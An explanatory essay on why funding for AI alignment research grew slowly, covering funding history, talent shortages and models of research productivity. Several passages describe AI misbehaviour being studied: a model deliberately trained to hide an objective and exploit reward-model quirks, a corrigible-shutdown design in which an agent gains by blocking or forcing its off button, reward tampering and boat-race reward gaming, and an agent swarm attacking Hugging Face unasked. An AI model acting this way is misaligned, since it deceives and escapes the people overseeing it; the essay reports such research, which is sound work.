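# Why funding for AI alignment research was not scaled up sooner

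## The claim that a year or two could make a difference

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. AI companies, charitable donors and governments fund it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, wrote that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", and developers used the time to advance alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He announced the essay on 12 September 2026 in a post on X, which Secondo Piano News reproduced in *L'AI fa paura, freniamo*.

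An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, whether or not it does what anyone wants. If so much depends on a year or two of alignment work before capabilities reach some critical point, why had nobody paid for the work earlier? The industry had raised enormous sums by 2026, and some wealthy donors had worried about the problem for years.

### What Amodei claimed

Amodei's claim depends on the extra time coming before models become critically capable, and on developers spending it on alignment. He did not promise that they would then have solved alignment, and his sentence gives no estimate of how large the risk is or how far it would fall. He went a little further in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that nobody can bring the risks to precisely zero, but the right choices can make them "very small". Lifland (2026) doubts that a year or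 two is enough in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no reason for believing that companies can build AI safely.

Amodei asked for more time, and did not say that money would be enough. He wanted to gain that time by "pacing", his word for deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. Two developments had changed his mind. AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building its successors, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like that could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

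That estimate gives some idea of how much he was asking for. If the botnet is roughly what he means by critical capability, an extra year or two on top of 6 to 12 months would multiply the remaining time by two to five. To get the same amount of work done in the original period, funders would need two to five times as many researchers, even on the generous assumption that twice as many people finish the work in half the time.

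A single company probably could not gain an extra year for alignment research on its own. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead over its rivals to use for it. Amodei's plan instead depends on companies and governments cooperating. Companies would let outside evaluators work in their offices and verify their safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and speed, and governments would eventually try to do the same internationally, including with China.

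*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a bleaker version of the argument. It starts from the possibility that, without significantly more time for alignment research, AI would kill or disempower the entire human species. Amodei's claim requires only that the risk is serious, that alignment work lowers it, and that the work takes longer than the present schedule allows.

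The Indian Express listed the uses that Amodei gave for the extra time. Researchers could work on bringing models into line with human values and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Companies would have longer to test their models and could reach what he calls "operational excellence". Most of this falls within alignment research as defined above, but operational excellence mostly falls outside it. It concerns how carefully a company runs its own training and security, which an outside donor can do little to improve with a grant.

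### What has to be true for the delay to be puzzling

Amodei made a claim about future time. Turning it into a question about past funding takes four further assumptions, which people who ask the question rarely spell out:

- Researchers could have made useful progress on alignment earlier, with the models and ideas they had.
- More money would have produced more of that progress.
- The money existed.
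- The people who held it wanted to spend it on alignment, and not on something else.

If all four assumptions were true, somebody should have paid for the work, so anyone who explains the delay has to reject at least one of them. Amodei rejects the assumption about earlier progress because he thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much. *We're not ready*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the opposite judgment about the models of its day. People who blame a shortage of able researchers, of mentors, or of grantmakers to find and oversee projects doubt that more money would have bought more progress. So do those who think researchers lacked access to chips and models that no ordinary grant could secure. The simplest explanation, that there was too little money, contradicts the assumption that the money existed. People who blame the incentives of AI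 companies think the money existed but its owners had other plans for it.

Each of these explanations can be right for different years. Funding may have been lacking in 2016 but plentiful in 2026, and a project that was impossible with one generation of models may have become easy with the next.

Extra time also differs from earlier funding because an extra year in 2027 would come with the models of 2027. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan in which the leading companies delay their pause until the last safe moment, so that alignment researchers can work with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. Scott Alexander admits that the plan is dangerous. If he is right about the value of late time, a researcher-year funded a decade ago was worth much less than one funded now, and Amodei's sentence is little evidence about whether earlier donors made a mistake. But research also builds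 on earlier work, and a field that trains people early has more of them when the late period arrives. The essay doesn't show how those two effects compare.

### What alignment research consists of, and what it needs

Whether money can buy progress on an alignment project depends on which resources the project uses, and these differ a lot between projects.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in 2025 by researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators, tested whether investigators could discover that a model was pursuing a goal it did not reveal. The researchers deliberately built such a model. Developers commonly train a language model against a reward model, an automated scorer that rates its answers, and these scorers have quirks. The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing many such quirks, then taught it to exploit them, even where a user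 would not want the result. One supposed quirk was that the scorer gave higher ratings to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes that did not call for it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not.

A project like that needs people who know how to train large models and study their internal workings. It needs compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models, because the researchers have to retrain a fairly capable model and then run it many times. It also needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep their weights secret, so an outside group with a generous grant can hire the people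 and rent the chips but still lack the weights, as the fourth team did.

The other example needs almost no resources. In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to design an AI agent that would let people switch it off. They imagined an agent that maximises a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Until somebody presses the off button, the agent maximises U_N, which represents its normal task. After that, it maximises U_S, which rewards shutting down.

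This simple design fails. If the agent expects a higher score from U_N than from U_S, it gains by stopping people from reaching the button. If it expects a higher score from U_S, it gains by getting the button pressed. Adding a correcting term that makes the two expected scores equal removes the agent's reason to interfere, but the agent still has no reason to keep the button working or to avoid building other agents that ignore it. The four researchers found no proposal that met all of their requirements.

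A funder of this work has to pay a few salaries, perhaps for a long time. The work also needed people able to do it, and it is much harder to say how a funder could use money to get them. Renting more chips would not have helped, and nobody needed permission from an AI company.

*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* draws a similar contrast. Under what it calls "iterative empiricism", researchers see a problem in a model, try an obvious fix, look at how well it works and apply the lesson to the next generation. Conceptual work can require one person to think deeply and combine many ideas, which historically seems to have taken decades. That figure is only an impression, but if it is even roughly right, an extra year or two would be enough for many rounds of experiments but only a small part of a hard conceptual problem. Amodei's claim therefore looks much more plausible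 for experimental work. The essay also raises the concern that experiments alone may not be enough, since a safeguard that holds when the next model is slightly more powerful can fail when it is vastly more powerful.

### Who could have paid

Money for alignment research comes from three sources. The largest AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, fund it from their own budgets. These frontier companies train the most capable models, and their researchers have ready access to the weights and much of the compute. Philanthropists fund nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. Governments award research grants and run their own institutes.

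Published funding figures often combine alignment research with safety research, the wider category that also includes testing, security and protection against misuse. For example, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode about Amodei's essay, mentions $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the US government's office for testing AI models, so the money counts as safety funding, but probably little of it goes to alignment research.

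The industry spends on another scale. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than the year before. The largest single grant for alignment research on the public record appears to be one of $160 million, also from 2026. The comparison is then

$160 million ÷ $725 billion ≈ 0.00022, or about 0.02%.

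At the planned rate the four companies would spend $160 million in just under two hours.

This comparison is crude. Companies buy buildings, chips and equipment because they expect to earn the money back from customers, whereas a research grant earns nothing. The calculation also compares a single grant with a year of capital spending by four companies, and it leaves out what those companies and other AI developers spend on alignment themselves, so it cannot be used to work out what share of AI spending goes to alignment. Still, a grant ten times as large would have come to about 0.2% of the capital plans, which makes it difficult to believe that the world could not afford more in 2026. The comparison is not evidence about what was affordable in 2016 or 2020.

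Anthropic's finances support the same conclusion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), goes through a dispute between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin, about what the company's conduct reveals. Calvin's evidence includes deals for $500 billion of compute, and Amodei's includes a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Neither is an alignment budget, since the fund can support many other things and Anthropic can use the compute to make its models more capable or to study whether they are safe. But a company able to sign such deals could plainly afford a large research programme if it chose to.

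### Whether they wanted to

In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that every week a company holds back a model, its rivals can release a better one and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Even if all the companies agreed that a slowdown would make AI safer, none would want to go first. She notes that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

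Her argument is about holding models back, and it only partly applies to research funding. A company can hire more alignment researchers and still release its next model on schedule. But alignment research does compete with the company's other work for compute, since a chip running an alignment experiment cannot train the next model or serve a paying customer at the same time.

David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be reconciled. As evidence, he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO, its first sale of shares to the public. One can accept much of this without thinking Amodei insincere, because the incentives would affect an honest chief executive too. Alberto,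 who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports readings of Amodei's essay that range from marketing for the IPO to a plan that goes nowhere near far enough, and he himself thinks Amodei is mostly honest.

Amodei answers that competition can also push companies toward safety. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This is Amodei's account of his own company, but Mowshowitz, who is often critical, accepts that several of its decisions required substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them.

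Donors do not face the same competition, but they have other uses for their money, including other ways of reducing the same risk. Herd and cousin_it (2026) observe in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* that people who worry about AI can spend on alignment or on slowing AI down, and that substantial money already goes to both. So a rich donor who is very worried about AI might still decline to fund alignment research. Alexander dates the shift toward slowing AI to about 2023, when the public reaction to ChatGPT made a global pause look more achievable. Before that, by his account, most people in the field thought a pause was unlikely and expected to depend on good alignment teams at the leading companies. If he remembers correctly, a preference for slowing AI down cannot explain why donors spent so little on alignment before then.

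## Money and people before 2023

### The first grants

Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff trace the field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI, but in 2005 it shifted its focus to the dangers of that technology. For years a small group of private donors funded this kind of work. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit, which invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of it.

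Nearly 300 applied. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that mostly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, decided that Musk's money could not cover all the good proposals and added $1,186,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced 37 awards totaling $7 million and averaging about $190,000. Some went to studies of autonomous weapons and of AI's effects on the economy, so only part of the money paid for alignment research.

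About one applicant in eight got a grant, which suggests the field was short of money, but Open Philanthropy also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's poll of its reviewers had implied. When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the first-year reports of those eight and judged that six had gone fairly well, while two had made less progress than expected. The sample is small, and Open Philanthropy was judging work it had paid for, but the weakest projects don't look like an obvious waste.

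Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought it had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. His boss, Holden Karnofsky, had the same worry about the whole field. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced in 2016 that the foundation would make AI risk a major priority, and explained that it was betting mainly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He lacked grantmakers and saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones that his staff could investigate and recommend quickly.

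The grants grew anyway. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million in 2016 for a new centre at Berkeley under the AI researcher Stuart Russell, its largest grant in the field until then. In March 2017 the foundation gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI and, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

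OpenAI was then a nonprofit that mostly worked on making AI more capable. It had asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, and the foundation replied by proposing general support and a partnership. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the main benefit would come from the partnership, in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and encourage alignment research there, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". So the largest AI grant of the period paid more for influence over OpenAI than for research. Campos and Schiff describe a lasting dispute about the grant. Critics say it helped OpenAI speed up AI progress, and defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the same money elsewhere, so the foundation at least gained some influence.

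Amodei had a part in these decisions. He sat on the review panel in 2015 and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. In 2017 he worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to his sister Daniela. He later explained why early alignment work had little to offer, having helped to choose some of it himself.

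### How much money and how many people

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (Stephen McAleese, 2023) collects others' estimates and adds McAleese's own, drawn from the funds' grant databases. Several of these estimates cover effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. All of them count safety funding broadly, without separating out alignment.

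| Year | Estimate | What it counts | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | about $9 million | all spending on AI safety | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | about $40 million | AI safety spending by effective altruists | 80,000 Hours, using Open Philanthropy's grants database |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | spending on reducing AI risk | the philosopher Toby Ord |
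| 2022 | about $115 million | AI safety grants from four funds | sum of McAleese's figures |

The 2022 figure combines $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn), and $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. It excludes the roughly 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's $5 million that originally came from Open Philanthropy.

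Spending clearly rose a lot over the five years, but the table doesn't show that it rose thirteenfold, because the rows count different things. The OpenAI grant alone came to $10 million a year, so the 2017 estimate can't have included a full year of it.

Companies paid for research too. McAleese guessed the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture, multiplied each by a typical salary and roughly doubled the result to cover other costs. His guesses imply a combined 25 to 95 people and a cost of about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). He thinks the cost estimate is probably too low because companies like OpenAI spend much more on compute than the nonprofits he used to set the multiplier.

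Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, published the best-known comparison of headcounts in 2023. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 people working on machine learning, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. He took the 300 from someone else's estimate of full-time technical safety researchers and considered it generous. The 100,000 was his own guess, based on the 30,000 people who attended one machine-learning conference in 2021. The true ratio could easily be two or three times higher or lower, but alignment would still be a tiny field. He counted about 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees on the team working on how to align systems smarter than their supervisors.

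### Why donors thought the field lacked people

A field is funding-constrained if good projects are ready to start but lack funding, and talent-constrained if it has money but too few people who can use it well. Until about 2022, most donors considered alignment talent-constrained. According to McAleese's summary, 80,000 Hours argued that a field can raise money quickly but needs years to train researchers, and even longer to produce people who can lead or mentor them.

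The donors' experience supported this. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on a grant, had heard from grantmakers that for several years they had generally been able to fund everything they found promising and still had money left. His *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) describes those conversations. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that Open Philanthropy, too, said a lack of opportunities had been the main limit on its spending on global catastrophic risks, which include AI. And Aschenbrenner, who complained loudly about the size of OpenAI's team, believed that OpenAI wanted to hire more alignment researchers but couldn't find enough great ones.

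A weakness of this evidence is that donors set the standard, so a shortage of projects above a foundation's bar reflects the height of the bar as well as the quality of the projects. McAleese similarly says that the answer depends on how one defines talent. He suggests asking whether the field would gain more from one extra talented person or from that person's salary, say $100,000. If capable people are waiting for jobs, the money is worth more because it can hire one of them straight away.

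The field may have lacked mentors more than beginners. SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced ones, accepted about 60 of 460 applicants for its summer 2023 programme. The programme cost less than $1 million, so McAleese doubts that money was the obstacle. He guesses that few people could have mentored the other 400, though he doesn't know how many of them deserved a place.

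Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, had given away about $2.6 billion by 2023. Some $307 million of that, or 12%, went to AI safety, and the rest went to global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Those choices are defensible, but it could have paid for a good deal more alignment research if it had thought the projects were worth it.

### Were the models too weak to study?

If Amodei is right, these shortages mattered much less. He writes that the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day, he says, could not act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. Working on their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He was writing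 about pauses, not grants, but if people would have learned almost nothing from an extra year of research in 2023, it is hard to see how they would have learned much more with extra money.

He has a strong case on deception. Researchers can't study how a model hides a goal until they have a model that can hide one. The auditing experiment of 2025 depended on such a model, and the attack on Hugging Face depended on agents that could work together. Karnofsky saw the difficulty in 2016, when he described a system that learns to maximise a reward signal and later discovers that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward. Only a sophisticated system would find that strategy, so it might look safe in every earlier test. Even Aschenbrenner, who wanted billion-dollar efforts, wrote that alignment was only then becoming a real science in which people could run experiments, unlike five years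 before.

The best evidence on the other side is partly Amodei's own work. In 2016 he, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems and proposed experiments that researchers could run with existing methods. One problem was that an agent may do damage on the way to its goal. To study it, they suggested giving an agent a simple task, such as moving a block, in a toy environment full of vases, and checking whether it learned to avoid breaking them without being told. Another was that agents may game their rewards. That year an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game stopped racing and circled through the same targets, which earned it a higher score than human players got. This was a kind of cheating, though it would be a stretch to call it deception, and it happened in a system much weaker than the chatbots of 2023.

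Later work also built on some of the early research. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare pairs of short video clips and say which looked better. Companies later used the same basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT and its rivals to follow instructions. Interpretability researchers developed many of their ideas on image-recognition networks before they turned to language models.

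How much this counts against Amodei depends on which systems one is worried about. Aschenbrenner thought human feedback worked fairly well for the models of 2023 but would probably fail once models produced work too complicated for people to judge. If so, the early research helped with the next systems but left the hardest problem unsolved, which is roughly what one would expect if Amodei were half right.

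His argument is much less convincing as an account of what donors were thinking. Karnofsky had once believed a version of it, that AI would change so much before transformative AI arrived that earlier technical work would be irrelevant. He had changed his mind by 2016. By then he thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that there was plenty worth doing. He also expected support for a growing field to pay off even if its first results did not. Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's AI programme, said in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that he was not certain growing the field was the right strategy, but that it at least gave them something to measure. Weak models may explain why more money would have bought less than people hoped, but not why Open Philanthropy spent slowly after 2016.

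### The FTX boom and collapse

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its Future Fund. By August, on McAleese's estimate, the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety, not far below Open Philanthropy's rate of spending that year. The grants ranged from $30,000 for prizes at a computer-vision conference to $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant.

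One person who replied to Wentworth's post remembered the fund as having "a low bar for funding". McAleese puts its acceptance rate at 4%, while the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals, accepted 19% and 54% of applications in two rounds in 2021. Both could be right, since the prospect of so much money probably attracted many people who would not otherwise have applied. The same commenter thought that the mere promise of FTX money had drawn new people into the field.

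FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Some grants that the FTX Future Fund had promised never arrived, and some organisations did not spend the money they had received, in case the bankruptcy court ordered them to return it. But the people who had joined the field still needed salaries. At the end of the year, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for funding to a level that would have ruled out 28% of its earlier grants. By early July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve, after spending about $1 million a month that spring.

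On 19 July 2023 Wentworth announced that the situation had reversed "within the past month or two". He had heard that Lightspeed Grants, a new fund with about $5 million to give away, had received far more promising applications than it could pay for. He admitted that he was passing on casual conversations and did not know whether the shortage would last. He concluded that grants for training and recruiting junior people now made a lot less sense. If grantmakers agreed, the lack of money in 2023 would have led to a shortage of experienced researchers a few years later.

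News of the funding shortage spread slowly. In August 2023, *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* described its author's six months of trying to choose between doing alignment research and taking a well-paid job and donating. None of the people the author consulted had mentioned that the field was short of money.

### The replies to Wentworth

Most of the replies to Wentworth agreed with him. Someone from the research nonprofit FAR said it could definitely use more money, but would still rather hire someone who met its standard than have them take another job and donate. Another commenter had asked staff at Open Philanthropy, who said their bottleneck was a lack of qualified grantmakers. A third commenter objected that the foundation had publicly raised its bar for funding after the collapse, and had said it did so because there was less money in total.

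Comparing the two funds' 2022 grants helps reconcile these accounts. Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants, averaging about $1.3 million. The Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging about $38,000, and its grantmakers apparently worked part-time. The commenter who made the comparison guessed that small grants take about as much effort to process as large ones, so a well-known organisation might get $1 million more easily than an unknown individual could get $10,000. On this view, the small fund was short of money, the large one was short of people to spend it, and both shortages hurt researchers without an established employer. Someone in the same discussion reported that rich individuals were offering money to professors of AI safety who had no good way to spend it.

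Somebody then asked why nobody was seeking public funding. Wentworth answered that he would prefer no funding at all. If a government put $100 billion into alignment, he argued, people with projects that had little to do with the real problem would soon make up more than 90% of the field. An idea's success in a field depends on whether the median researcher can recognise it as good work, so standards would drift, and grants would follow them. He thought cancer research had a milder form of this problem, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, and alignment has no such test.

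His critics replied that this was an objection to large sums, not to public ones, and that alignment was still smaller than linguistics. One noted that machine learning makes good progress despite being a huge field with a lot of public money, perhaps because experiments quickly show what works. Wentworth answered that the most dangerous problems in alignment are those that experiments don't reveal in time. He was unsure whether a large amount of undirected money would do net harm, leaving aside the risk that it would speed up capabilities. He was confident only that it would achieve at most a tenth of what simple multiplication suggests.

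A hundred billion dollars is almost 900 times what the four funds gave in 2022, so even if Wentworth is right, we can infer little from his argument about what would have happened if donors had doubled or tripled their spending. The 2015 grants are a better guide, though their results were mixed. After them, Open Philanthropy was somewhat more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research to get funding. But the grants also funded the eight projects that had been below the cut-off, and most of those went fairly well.

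## Whether more researchers make progress faster

Wentworth's doubts about very large sums were part of a longer argument, mostly between 2022 and 2024, over whether alignment research goes faster when more people do it. That depends on how the work can be divided. Many people can work at once on parallel tasks, such as testing hundreds of models for the same fault. In serial work, each step has to wait for the one before it, so adding people doesn't shorten it much.

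### Soares's case for serial work

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, argued in *a note about differential technological development* (2022) that a lot of alignment work is serial. He was responding to people who speed up AI but say their work helps alignment even more. In his hypothetical example, aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people at most intellectual work) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those years in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take at least 25 years to finish.

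With perfect planning, 40 people could do all of this in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Forty thousand people would also take 25 years, because the long pieces can't be sped up by adding people. Soares concluded that if AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is "a death sentence", even if the world gets all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange, because the long pieces would still need 25 years and only 24 would be left.

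He made up the 25-year figure for illustration, but he had a historical reason to expect that some parts of the work would take a long time. He thought that researchers in mathematics and physics often build a field on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation learns the technical machinery while still young enough to see the problem differently. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years of intense effort at the end won't be enough, however many talented people join. He counted developing theories of minds and optimisation as serial work. Observing how existing models behave was closer to parallel work, because a large enough group of people could do it.

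Soares also argued that even the leading researchers' programmes don't add up, or "stack". He accepted that paths to a solution differ in length and that an extra person shortens the expected time, but "not necessarily very much, and not linearly" (quoted in *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, 2024).

If alignment resembled the toy example, a lack of money would be a poor explanation for the delay. At the $100,000 salary McAleese used, the 100 serial person-years would cost $10 million, the amount Musk gave away in January 2015. But a funder can't tell in advance which four people to pay. The example is also a problem for Amodei's argument, because an extra year or two helps with a 25-year piece only if somebody has almost finished it.

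### Which work divides well

One commenter on Soares's note pointed out that his examples came almost entirely from mathematics and theory. The commenter argued that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, and cited how quickly technology advances in wartime. Someone replied that alignment wasn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knew how to solve it even in principle, but that many engineers could help once somebody did.

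Another commenter doubted that the field needs a complete theory, and thought a practical craft of alignment might be enough if it works on the next generation of models, which can then help researchers align the one after that. The craft would have to stay ahead of capabilities throughout, and the commenter expected this to require coordination so that nobody builds a model more powerful than people know how to align.

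Work in machine learning generally seems easy to divide among researchers, as one of Wentworth's critics had noted. In alignment, the work in the 2025 auditing experiment could be only partly divided. The teams could work at the same time, but only after other researchers had trained the model. The teams that succeeded all made the same discovery, which makes the result more convincing but doesn't multiply the progress.

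Interpretability is mixed as well. One commenter pointed out that somebody has to work out how to interpret transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, before many people can apply the method. The commenter also gave an example that supports Amodei's remark about bacteria: people can't interpret what a small network learns from handwritten digits, but can mostly interpret what a much deeper network learns from a large collection of photographs.

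Conceptual work may also divide better than Soares suggests. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* argues that ideas come partly from luck, so twice as many inventive people may be twice as likely to have one. If everyone searches independently and has the same small chance of success each month, N people take on average 1/N as long as one person to succeed. In practice, they could not all try the same thing, and other researchers would have to recognise the answer. Wentworth doubted that a large field could do that.

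Companies use similar reasoning when they back several designs at once to hedge against failure. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that combining parallel projects with later rounds earned higher profits, but that adding rounds beyond the second made little difference. If alignment is similar, extra time helps most when the field would otherwise get only one round. However, a company can usually tell which of its designs works, which is often the hard part in alignment.

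Some people thought that growth could make the field worse. Before FTX collapsed, a critic of rapid expansion reported that top researchers often complained about newcomers who lacked context and made it harder to think. The critic predicted that 10,000 people would end up chasing measurable stand-ins for progress. A supporter of growth replied that it would be very surprising if the field's best size happened to be its current size of about 150 researchers. Both relied mostly on anecdotes and analogies with other fields.

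### Would $100 billion help?

In 2024 a sceptic in an online discussion of AI safety spending expected disappointing results if a major country put $100 billion into the field straight away, because nobody knew which technical problems would hold back alignment or what future AI systems would look like. Tests and interpretability methods designed for one kind of model might be nearly useless for another kind ten years later. Wentworth had used the same figure to predict that weak projects would crowd out good ones, but the sceptic's objection applies even if every researcher is excellent.

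It is also an argument for waiting. The sceptic assumed that three years before AI transformed the world, researchers would have a decent idea of what they needed, and that prolonging that period was a safe bet. When someone asked how the sceptic knew those three years hadn't already begun, the sceptic put the chance that they had at less than 10%. If Amodei is right about how soon swarms of agents could become dangerous, the three years may well have begun, although he and the sceptic may have had different capabilities in mind.

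The sceptic was less opposed to more funding than the $100 billion remark suggests, and would have been very happy to see $50 billion come from smart donors. So part of the objection was to governments choosing the projects. The rest was about absorptive capacity, which is how much new money a field can turn into useful work in a given time. Even a donor who chooses projects better than a government can't pay people to solve problems that nobody has identified.

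### A simple model

A formula makes these disagreements easier to compare. Let N be the number of alignment researchers relative to today, so that N = 2 means twice as many, and suppose that

progress per year = N^λ.

The exponent λ (lambda) runs from 0, where extra people add nothing, to 1, where each extra person adds as much as each person already there. Soares's view of conceptual work implies that λ is close to 0. Someone who thinks experiments can be divided almost perfectly among researchers would put it close to 1.

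Today's researchers make 1 unit of progress in a year, so an extra year raises the total from 1 to 2. To reach 2 in one year, the field needs N^λ = 2. That takes twice the staff if λ = 1 and four times as many if λ = 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2.

Recruits also need time to learn. Suppose that they contribute nothing for six months and then work as well as everyone else. The existing staff make 0.5 units in the first half of the year, so the enlarged field has to make 1.5 in the second half, which means working at three times today's rate:

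0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

This takes three times the staff if λ = 1 and nine times if λ = 0.5. In the second case, each existing researcher would have eight newcomers to train, and the calculation is optimistic because it leaves out the time researchers would spend training them.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured λ for alignment, and six months is probably too short for people who have never done research. But the number of researchers needed depends heavily on whether progress is proportional to how many there are. Matching Amodei's extra year or two takes two to five times as many researchers if λ = 1, but 4 to 25 times as many if λ = 0.5, before allowing for training.

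The formula seems to ignore the fact that researchers solve the easy problems first, but this turns out not to matter for the comparison. Economists usually work with a fuller version, in which a technology of quality A improves at the rate

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × N^λ.

Here θ is a constant, and β describes how quickly progress gets harder as A rises. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) solve this equation in *Estimating Idea Production* and find that A^β rises in proportion to the sum of N^λ over time. If β is positive, each further unit of N^λ raises A by a smaller percentage, and the reduction is the same whether the unit came from an extra year or from extra staff. The rate at which extra staff can substitute for time therefore still depends only on λ.

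### What other fields suggest about λ

Economists have estimated λ for other kinds of research, and they call the loss from working in parallel "stepping on toes". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that when λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

The estimates are low. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier studies and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. At that value, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 15%. The estimates were higher in studies that measured research by labour, which is the relevant measure here. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older results between 0.10 and 0.56, several of them based on American patents.

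The best software example is Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have kept detailed records. Erdil and colleagues compared its improvement with the number of tests its developers ran each day, and estimated λ at about 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. This is the most precise of their estimates, but it measures the effect of running more tests rather than adding more people. They warn that they could not correct for developers running more tests when the work looked promising.

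Their other estimates are too imprecise to be very informative. For productivity in the US economy they got 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not rule out zero. The number of researchers and the level of productivity had risen together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that it is very hard to separate the effect of more people from the effect of harder problems. They calculated that 67 years of data contained about as much information on this point as three independent observations. For computer vision, which is much closer to alignment, they got 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.0.

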